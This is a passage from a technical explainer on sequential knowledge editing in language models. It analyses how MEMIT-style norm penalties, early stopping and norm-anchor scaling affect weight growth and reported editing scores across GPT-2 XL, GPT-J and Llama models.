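With λₙ = 0.01, the two divisors become 100.01 and 0.011, and E falls to 0.92. The update becomes Δ ≈ (0.005, 4.74), and the output rises by only 48% of the missing value. The first entry goes up slightly because more of the gap remains. The norm of the update and the strength of the edit both fall by nearly half, so in this example the penalty reduces the norm only by weakening the edit.

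The penalty partly protects against C being out of date. C describes the keys of the unedited model, and those keys change when earlier edits alter lower layers. The unpenalised update adds only about 0.08 to MEMIT's preservation term, so by that measure it would do little harm. But if the second component of an unrelated key drifts by 0.05, the output for that key moves by 0.45 without the penalty and by 0.24 with it.

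On CounterFact, Gupta and colleagues set λₙ to 10 for GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B and to 20 for Llama-3-8B. These values are much smaller than λ, which is 15,000 or 20,000, but λ multiplies the eigenvalues of C, many of which are small. On Llama-3-8B, the penalty therefore outweighs the preservation term in every direction where the keys' mean square is below 20/15,000, or about 0.0013.

### The same term as a numerical fix

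Researchers also add a multiple of the identity matrix purely to make sure that the inverse exists. MEMIT inverts λC + KKᵀ, a sum of terms of the form kkᵀ, where each k is a key. This sum is invertible only if the keys span every dimension, which takes at least 6,400 independent keys in GPT-2 XL and 16,384 in GPT-J. The original MEMIT computes C from about 44 million keys per layer, so it normally has enough independent keys.

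Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, wanted to avoid most of that precomputation, which takes 36 hours for GPT-J on a single GPU. They found that twice the theoretical minimum number of keys was enough for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. On Llama-2-7B, the keys in small samples were so strongly correlated that the matrix sometimes had no inverse when they edited fewer than 10 facts at once. They fixed this by adding a minor regularisation term, citing the ENCORE paper.

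A ridge term added as a numerical fix has the same algebra as a norm penalty and differs only in size. Adding 0.000001 in the example above would leave the update at (0.001, 9.08). A method described as using a ridge term therefore does not necessarily limit the norm.

An experiment on AlphaEdit does not separate these two roles. AlphaEdit projects each update onto directions that preserved keys hardly use, which makes MEMIT's λC unnecessary. The matrix it inverts still contains an identity matrix, which comes from a penalty on the size of the update, and terms built from the edited facts. Gupta, Preteepamornkul and colleagues (2025) removed the identity matrix to see how much AlphaEdit depends on it, in *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization*, the published version of the ENCORE paper. On both Llama models, edit success, the paraphrase score and the neighbourhood score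 all dropped to zero after 10,000 edits. The norm grew so fast that after about 300 edits it was too large for the software to represent.

Gupta and colleagues present this as evidence that limiting norm growth is essential. A simpler explanation is that the formula stopped working because it needs the inverse of a matrix that has none. After the first batch of 100 facts, the remaining terms have rank at most 100, while the matrix for Llama-3-8B has 14,336 rows and columns.

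The outputs also look like a numerical failure. Llama-2-7B produced only its marker for unknown tokens, and Llama-3-8B repeated an exclamation mark. Each is the first entry in its model's vocabulary, which software typically returns when none of the scores is a valid number. Invalid numbers would also explain how edit success and the neighbourhood score could both be zero. In a working model that ignores the prompt, the two would add up to about 100. A better test would shrink the identity term gradually while keeping the matrix invertible.

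### Each step or the cumulative change

In sequential editing, penalising the size of the current update has a very different effect from penalising the distance between the edited matrix and the original one.

Let W₀ be the matrix before any edit and W the matrix before the current update. To penalise the cumulative change, replace λₙ‖Δ‖² with λₙ‖W + Δ − W₀‖². The derivative gains a term λₙ(W − W₀), and the solution becomes

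Δ = [(V − WK)Kᵀ − λₙ(W − W₀)](λC + KKᵀ + λₙI)⁻¹

The extra term, −λₙ(W − W₀), pulls the matrix back towards its original weights at every update, whatever the new facts are. Along a direction that the new keys don't use, each update removes a fraction λₙ / (λcᵢ + λₙ) of the earlier change. In the example, that fraction is 91% in the second direction, which contains almost all of the edit. One unrelated update would cut the edit from 48% of the missing value to about 5%. A cumulative penalty of this strength would therefore erase earlier facts unless another term protected them.

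The penalty in the ENCORE paper must apply to each update separately, although the paper's wording suggests a cumulative penalty. Gupta and colleagues penalise ‖Ŵ − W₀‖², where Ŵ is the edited matrix, and call W₀ the original weight matrix. They use the same W₀ in the preservation term and in the residual V − W₀K. If W₀ were always the matrix before any edit, nothing in the objective would depend on earlier edits, and each update would start again from the unedited matrix and add only the latest 100 facts. Their Llama-3-8B model could not then have reached 85.7% edit success across all 10,000 facts, so W₀ must be the matrix at the start of each update. This is consistent with the published solution, which has no term pulling the weights back towards the unedited matrix.

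A penalty on each step slows the growth of the total weight change without limiting it. The worst-case norm of a single-fact update drops from ‖r‖ / (2√μ) to ‖r‖ / (2√(μ + λₙ)), where μ is the smallest eigenvalue of λC. In the example, it drops from 15.8 to 4.8. But writing the example fact repeatedly with the same target would close 48% of the remaining gap each time, and the cumulative change would approach (0.011, 9.89), which is larger than the single unpenalised update.

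Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Sequential Model Editing*, proved that common locate-and-edit formulas can make the weight matrix's norm grow exponentially when nothing explicitly controls it. A fixed penalty on each step slows this growth, but it could still be exponential if the residuals keep growing along with the matrix's norm.

*LyapLock* (2025) limits the loss of old knowledge over the whole stream of edits and splits this long-term limit into a solvable problem for each step. It uses Lyapunov optimisation, which keeps a running tally of how far past steps have exceeded the limit and makes the next step more cautious when the tally is higher. The reported edit success is on average 11.89% higher than that of the best earlier methods, in streams of more than 10,000 edits. In contrast, ENCORE's λₙ stays fixed across updates, however far the matrix has moved.

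### Editing scores after 10,000 facts

Gupta and colleagues tested the penalty by writing 10,000 facts into a model in batches of 100, then scoring it on all of them. The scores below, from the published version, are edit success, paraphrase score and neighbourhood score, in that order.

| Dataset | Model | λₙ | MEMIT | MEMIT with norm penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | Llama-3-8B | 20 | 49.7 / 49.3 / 51.3 | 85.7 / 77.1 / 58.5 |
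| CounterFact | Llama-2-7B | 10 | 81.0 / 64.7 / 61.0 | 87.9 / 79.1 / 59.7 |
| CounterFact | GPT-2 XL | 10 | 94.0 / 79.9 / 57.9 | 93.9 / 80.9 / 58.0 |
| zsRE | Llama-3-8B | 20 | 96.5 / 90.3 / 48.9 | 90.4 / 84.6 / 49.1 |
| zsRE | Llama-2-7B | 10 | 79.5 / 74.3 / 41.8 | 88.7 / 84.1 / 48.0 |
| zsRE | GPT-2 XL | 40 | 74.6 / 61.8 / 22.4 | 74.5 / 61.9 / 23.4 |

On CounterFact, the overall score, which combines all three, rose from 50.1 to 71.9 on Llama-3-8B and from 67.9 to 73.6 on Llama-2-7B. It barely changed on GPT-2 XL, going from 74.2 to 74.5. In the preprint, the Llama-2-7B score with the penalty was 74.9 at the same listed settings, so differences of about a point between methods mean little. The gain on Llama-3-8B is far too large to be noise.

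The benefit of the penalty depends on how badly MEMIT performs without it. The penalty helped most where MEMIT had fallen to chance, helped moderately on Llama-2-7B, and made no difference on GPT-2 XL. On zsRE with Llama-3-8B, MEMIT still had 96.5% edit success after 10,000 facts, and the penalty lowered this to 90.4% while barely improving the neighbourhood score.

Even in the best case, the model recovers only partially. Its neighbourhood score of 58.5 with the penalty is much closer to chance than to the 89.3 that Liu and colleagues measured on the unedited instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B. Generation entropy also stayed low, at 367 with the penalty and 373 without it, so the text was about equally repetitive in both cases. Entropy rose above 500 only when Gupta and colleagues also stopped the search for target values early.

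With both changes, the edited layers' share of the residual stream returned to nearly its original distribution, as the norm-growth explanation predicts. This would be stronger evidence for that explanation if early stopping had not changed at the same time, since shorter target vectors should also reduce that share.

### How weaker edits can give higher scores

The penalty weakens every edit but can raise edit success by 36 points, mainly because of when success is tested. After 100 batches, the latest batch makes up only 1% of the facts, so the score depends mostly on whether old edits survive. Writing a fact more strongly doesn't help if the model later collapses.

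The shortfall in each update also matters less than the example suggests, because MEMIT works on the remaining gap at each layer it edits. Suppose the update at each of five layers produces only 48% of its target change. If these changes pass unaltered to the top edited layer, the edit still closes about 73% of the gap. On CounterFact, that can easily be enough, because the new object only has to be more probable than the old one.

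Smaller updates also disturb earlier facts less, but this can't fully explain the gain. In the two-dimensional example, the penalty shrinks the intended change and its side effects on similar keys by almost the same factor. A later edit therefore damages an earlier one about as much, relative to the earlier edit's strength, as it would without the penalty. Avoiding collapse is probably the larger benefit, which would explain why healthy models gained nothing.

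Liu and colleagues' tests at different fixed strengths show the same trade-off. They used their method, GEDIT, to write 10,000 CounterFact facts into Llama-3-8B, holding the weight of its main preservation term fixed for each run. An edit counted as successful only if the new object was the model's top prediction. Raising the weight from 5,000 to 15,000 increased edit success from 66.1% to 76.3%, but raising it to 50,000 reduced success to 38.6%. The model did better on unrelated facts with each increase. The term limits changes to outputs rather than limiting the norm directly, but the same logic applies. Up to a point, a stronger penalty saves more facts from later damage than it leaves too weakly written.

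Editing in larger batches, which takes fewer steps, is another way to limit the damage. With batches of 1,000 facts, plain MEMIT had an overall CounterFact score of 78.0 on Llama-2-7B, compared with 73.6 for the penalised version with batches of 100. On Llama-3-8B, larger batches raised MEMIT's score only to 63.6, so the penalty helped more on that model. Larger batches are probably worth trying first when the edits can wait to be grouped.

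### Why EMMET gains nothing

Gupta and colleagues also added the penalty to EMMET, which requires each new fact to hit its target exactly. On Llama-2-7B, plain EMMET scored 76.3 overall. The best overall score with a penalty was 74.1, at λₙ = 20. The setting that best preserved general ability, λₙ = 100, scored 72.6, and general ability was not appreciably better than with plain EMMET. The preprint also reports 74.3 for plain EMMET on the same model and dataset, so the apparent loss at λₙ = 20 may be noise, but it is clearer that the penalty did not raise the overall score.

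They leave the theoretical reason open, but the two-dimensional example suggests one. With an exact constraint, the update has to deliver the full missing value whatever the penalty is. The penalised solution for one fact is

Δ = r kᵀA⁻¹ / (kᵀA⁻¹k), where A = λC + λₙI

so the penalty can change the direction of the update but can't make the edit weaker. The table compares this with penalised MEMIT for the same key and missing value.

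| λₙ | MEMIT's update | Share of missing value delivered | EMMET's update (always delivers 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.001, 9.08) | 91% | (0.001, 9.99) |
| 0.01 | (0.005, 4.74) | 48% | (0.011, 9.89) |
| 1 | (0.010, 0.10) | 2% | (0.498, 5.02) |

The penalty that halves MEMIT's update shrinks EMMET's by only 1%. Halving EMMET's update takes a penalty 100 times as strong, and the update then has to produce half of the missing value through the first direction, which ordinary text uses heavily. The update's preservation term increases about 250-fold.

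This fits the measured scores. EMMET's neighbourhood score fell from 58.1 to 54.4 at λₙ = 20 and to 53.7 at λₙ = 100, while edit success changed by less than four points. In practice, the small term that stabilises EMMET's inverse makes its constraint slightly soft, so the contrast with MEMIT is less sharp than the table suggests. EMMET also had less room to improve, since its overall score without a penalty was already at least as high as penalised MEMIT's on the same model.

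The result complicates the case against norm growth, because if a large norm were harmful in itself, reducing it should help any method that produces one. A more careful claim would be that the penalty helps when a method can reduce the norm by making weaker edits, and can backfire when the method has to make the change elsewhere.

### Setting the strength for each edit

Gupta and colleagues describe a trade-off in setting λₙ. A very high value protects the model completely but prevents any editing, while a very low one lets the norm grow. The right value depends on the model and the data, and they chose values from 10 to 40.

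The right setting also depends on the fact. In the two-dimensional example with λₙ = 0.01, the key (1, 0.1) received 48% of its missing value. A key of (1, 0.05) would receive 19%, and one of (1, 0.2) would receive 78%. A single setting is therefore too strict for some facts in a stream and too loose for others.

The GEDIT paper addresses this by adjusting the strength to each edit. Liu and colleagues call E, the quantity that determines how much of the residual an edit delivers, the edit's editability. For plain MEMIT it is E = kᵀC⁻¹k / λ. They choose a target c for this number and solve for the strength:

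λ = kᵀC⁻¹k / c

Every edit then delivers the same share of its residual, c / (1 + c). At c = 1.25, a value the paper uses for several methods, the share is 56%. The preservation term is weaker for hard edits, whose keys lie mainly in directions that preserved keys use heavily, and stronger for easy edits.

They first checked whether a single, carefully tuned strength would work as well, trying five values from 5,000 to 50,000 on two models and two datasets. No fixed value suited every combination. GEDIT itself did best at about 20,000 on GPT-J with CounterFact, but its edit success on Llama-3-8B with zsRE peaked at 10,000. A version of MEMIT that protects earlier edits scored zero on Llama-3-8B with CounterFact at every strength up to 20,000, but reached 40.2% edit success at 50,000. Testing it only at MEMIT's usual setting of 15,000 would have suggested that the method itself had failed.

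Adaptive strength helped a lot in some cases. On GPT-J, after 10,000 CounterFact edits, it raised edit success from 26.7% to 78.1% for the same version of MEMIT and from 54.6% to 77.5% for EMMET. AlphaEdit's edit success on GPT-J barely changed, at 83.7% and 84.1%. On Llama-3-8B, adaptive strength delayed AlphaEdit's collapse from about 2,000 edits to about 5,000 but did not prevent it.

These experiments vary λ, the weight on preserved keys, for MEMIT and the size term for AlphaEdit, but they don't test an adaptive version of ENCORE's penalty. Adapting that penalty would be easy, since E falls steadily as λₙ rises and a simple search could find the λₙ that gives E = c. However, the formula covers one fact at a time, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it offers no guarantee for batches, where edits can conflict. The method also still requires choosing c.

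Adaptive strength can also work against the original purpose of a norm penalty, because giving every fact the same share of its target requires the largest weight changes for the facts that are hardest to write. In the example, λₙ must fall to about 0.001 for the key (1, 0.05) to reach c = 1.25, and the update then has a norm of 11.0, compared with 3.7 under the fixed λₙ of 0.01.

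## Limiting the strength of the target value

The norm penalty acts on the least-squares step of an edit. Another way to keep weight changes small is to choose a smaller target value. If gradient descent returns a longer vector than is needed to store the new fact, the matrix has to change more to produce it.

### Why the search for a target overshoots

In MEMIT, Meng and colleagues add a vector δ to the residual stream and choose it by minimising the average −log P(Singapore) over random prefixes. This loss keeps falling as the probability approaches 1, so further gradient descent on δ can always reduce it.

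Suppose that only two answers compete and that the new answer's logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) exceeds the old one's by s. The new answer's probability is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and its loss is log(1 + e⁻ˢ). If s starts at −5, the new answer has a probability of 0.7%. It overtakes the old answer at s = 0, but the search continues, and at s = 4.6 the probability is 99%. If s rises in proportion to the length of δ, nearly half of the final length only raises the probability of an answer that is already the more likely one.

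In the ENCORE paper, Gupta and colleagues measured this overshoot on 1,000 CounterFact facts, edited one at a time. They compared the average probability of an edited fact with the probability that the unedited model gives to facts it learned in training. The last two columns show the effect of stopping the search early.

| Method | Model | Facts already known | Edited facts | Edited facts, early stopping | Seconds per edit, without and with early stopping |
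|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 1.60 / 0.97 |
| MEMIT | Llama-2-7B | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 4.84 / 2.79 |
| MEMIT | Llama-3-8B | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 8.71 / 3.31 |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 1.49 / 0.83 |
| AlphaEdit | Llama-2-7B | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 5.89 / 2.69 |
| AlphaEdit | Llama-3-8B | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 9.44 / 3.43 |
| EMMET | GPT-2 XL | 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 1.26 / 0.63 |
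| EMMET | Llama-2-7B | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 6.61 / 1.86 |
| EMMET | Llama-3-8B | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 7.65 / 1.86 |

An unedited model doesn't give a known fact a probability near 1, partly because a sentence can continue in many acceptable ways. It might follow "The capital of Malaysia is" with "the" or "located". If an edit gives its target a probability of 0.99, all other continuations share the remaining 0.01.

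MEMIT gives edited facts the least extreme probabilities on GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B, probably because its soft constraint only partly enforces the target value. EMMET enforces it almost fully, so its probabilities better reflect the target value the search found.

The published objective for δ has no term that limits its length, but MEMIT's released code does include some limits. It allows a fixed number of gradient steps, adds a small penalty on the length of δ, and caps that length at a fraction of the length of the vector it is added to. It also stops early if the loss drops below 0.05. These limits are loose. A loss of 0.05 corresponds to a probability of about 95%, well past the point where the new answer becomes the most likely one. The cap is relative to the current model, so it gets looser as earlier edits lengthen the vectors in the residual stream.

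### Stopping at the most probable token

Gupta and colleagues replace the loss threshold with most-probable early stopping. The search ends when the new answer becomes the model's top prediction on every prompt used in the optimisation. These prompts put different random prefixes before the same question. The search therefore continues until the new answer ranks first on the hardest prompt, and may still overshoot a little on the others.

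The rule has one setting, the number of extra gradient steps after the target first becomes the top prediction. On CounterFact, the chosen values were 0 or 1 for EMMET and AlphaEdit, and 1 or 2 for MEMIT. On zsRE, the highest was 5, for MEMIT on GPT-2 XL. The method therefore still needs tuning for each model and dataset, but only over a small range.

Early stopping cut the time per edit by 39% to 76%, because every step of the search requires a forward and a backward pass through the model.

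In a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, the most probable token can have a probability far below 50%, so ranking first is a weak requirement for a new answer. This is a particular problem for MEMIT, because its soft constraint can deliver only part of the target value. If the full value is barely enough to rank the new answer first, part of it may be too little. With MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, the edited facts had an average probability of only 0.14, compared with 0.39 for facts the model already knew, even though the listed setting for this combination includes two extra steps. EMMET, which delivers the full target value, stayed between 0.47 and 0.61. The partial delivery may also explain why MEMIT needs more extra steps.

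The next table shows CounterFact scores from the ENCORE preprint after editing 10,000 facts in batches of 100. Each cell gives edit success, paraphrase score and neighbourhood score, with the overall score in brackets.

| Method | Model | Without early stopping | With early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 94.0 / 79.9 / 57.9 (74.2) | 91.4 / 73.7 / 61.7 (73.7) |
| MEMIT | Llama-2-7B | 81.0 / 64.7 / 61.0 (67.9) | 88.4 / 70.8 / 65.9 (73.9) |
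| MEMIT | Llama-3-8B | 49.7 / 49.3 / 51.3 (50.1) | 65.8 / 57.6 / 50.3 (57.2) |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 88.6 / 70.3 / 56.0 (69.2) | 95.5 / 82.1 / 60.0 (76.3) |
| AlphaEdit | Llama-2-7B | 61.1 / 55.9 / 53.8 (56.7) | 84.2 / 74.9 / 62.9 (72.9) |
| AlphaEdit | Llama-3-8B | 72.7 / 63.4 / 52.9 (61.9) | 88.4 / 82.1 / 56.5 (72.8) |
| EMMET | GPT-2 XL | 79.3 / 67.5 / 52.4 (64.5) | 95.1 / 79.5 / 56.3 (73.4) |
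| EMMET | Llama-2-7B | 95.0 / 84.1 / 55.8 (74.3) | 96.8 / 88.4 / 58.4 (77.4) |
| EMMET | Llama-3-8B | 85.0 / 75.1 / 49.1 (66.0) | 93.0 / 86.1 / 55.7 (74.4) |

The overall score rose in eight of the nine cases. The exception is MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, where the edits fell short of their targets. There, the paraphrase score fell by six points and the neighbourhood score rose by four, as one would expect from weaker edits to a model that had not collapsed.

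EMMET's gains are the most informative, because a norm penalty could only redirect its updates and didn't improve its scores. Early stopping shortens the target value vector, and it raised EMMET's overall score by 3 to 9 points. This supports the view that the norm penalty helps MEMIT mainly by weakening its edits.

Gupta and colleagues see the improvement as evidence that overfitting to the edited facts damages the model. That may be right, but early stopping both lowers the model's confidence and shortens the vector, so the experiment can't distinguish harm caused by overconfidence from harm caused by large weight changes.

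### ENCORE's combined scores

With both early stopping and the norm penalty, ENCORE reached the following CounterFact scores after the same 10,000 facts:

- GPT-2 XL: 93.2 / 78.0 / 60.0, for an overall score of 74.6
- Llama-2-7B: 92.6 / 82.6 / 60.4, for an overall score of 76.0
- Llama-3-8B: 88.8 / 78.2 / 60.1, for an overall score of 73.7

Most of ENCORE's improvement comes from the norm penalty. On Llama-3-8B, the penalty alone gave an overall score of 71.9, and early stopping alone gave 57.2. Early stopping contributes more to speed. On the same model, an edit takes 3.35 seconds with ENCORE and 8.71 with MEMIT. Early stopping also makes the generated text less repetitive, raising the model's generation entropy from 367 to 524.

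In the ENCORE paper, EMMET with early stopping had slightly higher editing scores than ENCORE on both Llama models, as did AlphaEdit with early stopping on GPT-2 XL. On zsRE with Llama-3-8B, plain MEMIT had 96.5% edit success and ENCORE had 93.2%. The case for the combination therefore depends mostly on how much general ability the model keeps.

### An identity for the growth of the matrix

Early stopping limits the length of the target vector only indirectly. If earlier edits have made the model harder to steer, the new answer may need a longer vector to become the top prediction, and early stopping does not prevent this. In *Norm Anchors*, Liu and colleagues address the length directly, starting from an exact formula for how one edit changes the norm of the matrix.

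Take a single fact with an exact constraint, and let C be the identity matrix. Write v_old = Wk for the value before the edit and v_new for the target. The update is then

Δ = (v_new − v_old)kᵀ / ‖k‖²

In the expansion ‖W + Δ‖² = ‖W‖² + ‖Δ‖² + 2⟨W, Δ⟩, the last two terms are

‖Δ‖² = ‖v_new − v_old‖² / ‖k‖²

2⟨W, Δ⟩ = 2(v_new − v_old)·v_old / ‖k‖²

where the second line uses Wk = v_old. Expanding the squares and adding the two cancels every product of v_new and v_old, which leaves

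‖Wₙ‖² = ‖Wₙ₋₁‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖²

The matrix's norm grows exactly when the new value is longer than the old one. For example, if ‖W‖² = 100, ‖k‖² = 4, ‖v_old‖² = 9 and ‖v_new‖² = 25, the edit adds (25 − 9)/4 = 4 to the squared norm, bringing it to 104. The norm itself goes from 10 to about 10.2.

The direction of v_new changes the size of the update but not this result. With these numbers, ‖Δ‖ is 1 if v_new points the same way as v_old, and 4 if it points the opposite way. If v_new = −v_old, the old value is reversed but not lengthened. The update then has a norm of 3, almost a third of the norm of the whole matrix, yet the matrix's squared norm stays at 100.

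A penalty on ‖Δ‖ is therefore an imprecise way to limit norm growth. It penalises the reversal more than the update of size 1, even though the reversal adds nothing to the norm and the smaller update adds 4 to the squared norm. The reversal may still do harm, because a large update can change the outputs for other keys without changing the norm.

If a soft constraint makes only part of the change, the identity still holds with v_new replaced by the value that W actually returns after the edit. For a general C, Liu and colleagues show that it also holds with WC^(1/2) in place of W and C^(−1/2)k in place of k. This version is arguably more useful, because ‖WC^(1/2)‖² equals the average squared length of the outputs for preserved keys. As long as C still describes the model's keys, the identity then tracks the length of the edited layer's outputs on ordinary text, and the argument that edited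 layers dominate the others depends on that length.

### From the identity to exponential growth

The identity alone doesn't say how fast the matrix will grow over many edits. For that, Liu and colleagues rely on three regularities that they observed during editing. The length of the keys hardly changes, and the average squared lengths of the old and new values both rise roughly in a straight line with ‖W‖²:

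average ‖v_old‖² ≈ s_old ‖W‖² + b_old

average ‖v_new‖² ≈ s_new ‖W‖² + b_new

The slope for new values, s_new, was consistently larger than s_old. Putting both lines into the identity gives, on average,

‖Wₙ‖² ≈ R ‖Wₙ₋₁‖² + (b_new − b_old) / ‖k‖², where R = 1 + (s_new − s_old) / ‖k‖²

R is greater than 1, so the squared norm grows exponentially if new values are initially longer than old ones on average.

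In the same example, suppose both lines pass through zero, with s_old = 0.09 and s_new = 0.25, so R is 1.04. After 100 edits, the squared norm has grown from 100 to about 5,050, and the norm from 10 to 71. If the gap between new and old values had stayed at its initial 16, the squared norm would have reached only 500, and the norm about 22. The difference comes from the feedback from the matrix to the target values.

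The identity and the step from the fitted lines to exponential growth are both proved. The lines are measurements and may not hold for every model or dataset, but they are plausible. Old values get longer because they are outputs of W. New values probably get longer because later layers respond to the direction of the residual stream, and turning a longer vector through the same angle takes a larger addition. As a check, Liu and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the norm against the number of MEMIT edits on Llama-3-8B and GPT-J, and the points lay close to a straight line.

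### Rescaling every value to one length

Norm-anchor scaling breaks the feedback by giving every target value the same length. Before the editing starts, Liu and colleagues solve for the target values of 1,000 random facts on the unedited model and compute their root-mean-square length, τ. During editing, gradient descent finds a value v̂ as usual, and the method replaces it with

v_new = τ v̂ / ‖v̂‖

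This changes the length of v̂ but keeps its direction. Unlike a cap, it also lengthens values that are shorter than τ.

If ‖v_new‖ is fixed at τ, the identity implies that one edit can add at most τ²/‖k‖² to the squared norm. So if the keys keep their length, the norm can grow no faster than the square root of the number of edits, which rules out exponential growth. This bound doesn't depend on the fitted lines, but the stronger result that the norm levels off depends on the fitted line for old values. As W grows, the old values get longer, and growth stops on average once they are as long as the new ones. The squared norm then settles near (τ² − b_old)/s_old. In the example, with τ² = 25, the squared norm settles at about 278, which is a norm of about 16.7.

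The rescaling adds almost nothing to the time per edit. Estimating τ from 1,000 facts takes about eight minutes for Llama-3-8B on one H100 GPU, and 100 facts give nearly the same estimate. The exact τ doesn't seem critical. When Liu and colleagues deliberately chose facts with short or long value vectors, τ ranged from 4.64 to 5.95, but the overall CounterFact score after 4,000 edits changed by only 0.9 points.

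### How long anchored editors last

Liu and colleagues define the collapse point as the first checkpoint at which the overall CounterFact score is 60 or lower. They added anchoring to four editors and wrote facts one at a time. The editors were MEMIT and AlphaEdit, along with PRUNE, which restrains the singular values of the weight change, and RECT, which leaves many weights unchanged.

| Editor | Llama-3-8B, without anchoring | Llama-3-8B, with anchoring | GPT-J, without anchoring | GPT-J, with anchoring |
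|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 400 | 1,500 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| PRUNE | 400 | 1,500 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| RECT | 400 | 1,400 | 2,800 | 4,800 |
| AlphaEdit | 4,000 | none in over 20,000 edits | 17,000 | none in over 20,000 edits |

Anchoring delayed the collapse in every case but prevented it only for AlphaEdit. It also suppressed the growth of the matrix norm in MEMIT, so MEMIT should have lasted much longer if the norm were the whole problem. The definition of collapse may partly explain this. MEMIT doesn't protect earlier edits, so later ones can bring the score down to 60 even if the model otherwise works.

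Anchoring raised success by 37.4 percentage points, from 51.9% to 89.3%, averaged over the four editors and all three CounterFact scores. This gain was measured at the point where each unanchored editor collapsed, which by definition is when it had just failed, so it overstates the benefit for a short stream of edits.

The full streams give a fairer picture. When Liu and colleagues report a result for norm-anchor scaling as a method in its own right, they mean AlphaEdit with anchoring. These are its scores after 20,877 CounterFact edits and 19,086 zsRE edits, next to those of plain AlphaEdit:

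| Model | CounterFact, AlphaEdit | CounterFact, with anchoring | zsRE, AlphaEdit | zsRE, with anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 66.3 / 58.8 / 50.0 | 98.0 / 82.7 / 60.4 | 22.3 / 20.3 / 1.6 | 93.2 / 88.3 / 32.2 |
| GPT-J | 62.7 / 54.6 / 54.7 | 98.7 / 90.7 / 60.8 | 86.1 / 79.4 / 21.8 | 92.1 / 85.0 / 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.6 / 58.4 / 69.0 | 90.4 / 55.1 / 73.2 | 97.3 / 86.2 / 40.2 | 96.8 / 88.1 / 42.5 |
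| GPT-2 XL | 73.9 / 58.2 / 54.2 | 91.7 / 73.2 / 56.8 | 43.6 / 35.9 / 10.5 | 58.5 / 49.3 / 12.8 |

The gains on Llama-3-8B are very large, and the anchored model also kept usable scores on GLUE tasks to the end of the CounterFact stream. But its neighbourhood score there was only 60.4, down from 89.8 before editing, so anchoring preserves the edits much better than it preserves similar facts.

### Does anchoring weaken each edit?

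The norm penalty improves stability but weakens edits, and anchoring could in principle do the same. To test this, Liu and colleagues made 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, starting from the unedited model each time. With MEMIT, edit success stayed at 98.2% when anchoring was added, and the paraphrase score rose from 80.3% to 82.1%. With AlphaEdit, edit success rose by 1 point and the paraphrase score by 2.9 points. These small improvements might occur because anchoring lengthens short values.

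A harder test used only the quarter of the facts whose values anchoring shortened the most. On these facts, MEMIT's edit success fell from 100% to 99.2% and its paraphrase score from 90.8% to 88.0%, while neither of AlphaEdit's scores fell. These losses are much smaller than the gains over a long stream of edits.

This differs from the norm penalty, probably because of when the rescaling takes effect. On an unedited model, τ is by construction a typical length for a target value, so rescaling changes little. It becomes restrictive only later, when the feedback would otherwise have made the values much longer.

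Anchoring also kept accuracy from falling on MQuAKE, a set of questions that can only be answered by combining several facts, some of them edited. After 100 edits, AlphaEdit's accuracy was 16.7% with anchoring and 16.2% without it. After 3,000 edits, it was 17.5% with anchoring and 0.04% without it.

### Easy and hard facts in different orders

A length measured once, on the unedited model, might suit some parts of a sequence of edits better than others. Liu and colleagues therefore sorted the first 4,000 CounterFact facts by difficulty, measured by the size of the update MEMIT would make on the unedited model. They then edited the facts in three orders: the original, easy to hard, and hard to easy.

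Plain AlphaEdit scored 81.8, 82.8 and 54.7 overall after 1,500 edits in these three orders. With anchoring, it scored 86.3, 84.9 and 87.7. MEMIT was just as sensitive to the order after 300 edits, scoring 85.9, 84.9 and 51.5, but with anchoring it scored between 90.5 and 91 in all three.

The failures when hard facts are edited first fit the feedback account well. Hard facts need large updates, which enlarge the matrix early on and make every later target longer than it would otherwise have been. Anchoring offers only limited protection, since by 1,000 edits anchored MEMIT had dropped to 68.6 with hard facts first, compared with 80.3 in the original order.

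### ENCORE on a longer stream

Liu and colleagues made the most direct comparison with ENCORE's two remedies by writing in 32,541 facts one at a time from WikiBigEdit, a dataset of real changes to the Wikidata knowledge base. ENCORE collapsed at around 25,000 edits, and by the end it scored 4.8% on edit success, 3.8% on reworded questions and 2.9% on facts that should not have changed. Adding anchoring, with nothing else altered, raised these scores to 76.8%, 67.8% and 45.9%.

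This stream has over 300 times as many updates as ENCORE's own tests, but the collapse still shows that combining a soft penalty on each update with a limit on confidence doesn't bound the norm.

Anchoring also helped LyapLock, which restricts updates more tightly when past ones have exceeded a limit. Its edit success rose from 62.6% to 75.7%. AlphaEdit with anchoring reached 80.5%, though ENCORE with anchoring did slightly better on the unrelated facts.

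### Where anchoring was not the best choice

On Qwen2.5-7B, anchoring lowered AlphaEdit's paraphrase score on CounterFact from 58.4% to 55.1%. Plain fine-tuning reached 69.3% on the same stream, but its neighbourhood score was only 42.2%. Anchoring also slightly lowered AlphaEdit's edit success on zsRE with this model, so there was little feedback left for anchoring to fix.

Other methods protected unrelated facts better on zsRE. UltraEdit, an editor that normalises gradients, scored 50.3% on Llama-3-8B and 28.2% on GPT-J, compared with 32.2% and 22.2% for AlphaEdit with anchoring.

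After 10,000 zsRE edits to GPT-2 XL, ENCORE scored 86.4 / 77.3 / 24.7, clearly better than AlphaEdit with anchoring, which scored 72.4 / 64.6 / 16.9 with one fact per update. But the anchored method reached 97.1 / 87.7 / 43.2 with 500 facts per update, so batch size made more difference here than the choice between ENCORE and anchoring.

On zsRE with Qwen2.5-7B, the anchored method had 72.2% edit success after 10,000 single edits but 96.8% after the full stream of 19,086. These results look inconsistent, and Liu and colleagues don't explain the gap, so the figures for this model deserve some caution.

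### Normalising gradients over the whole stream

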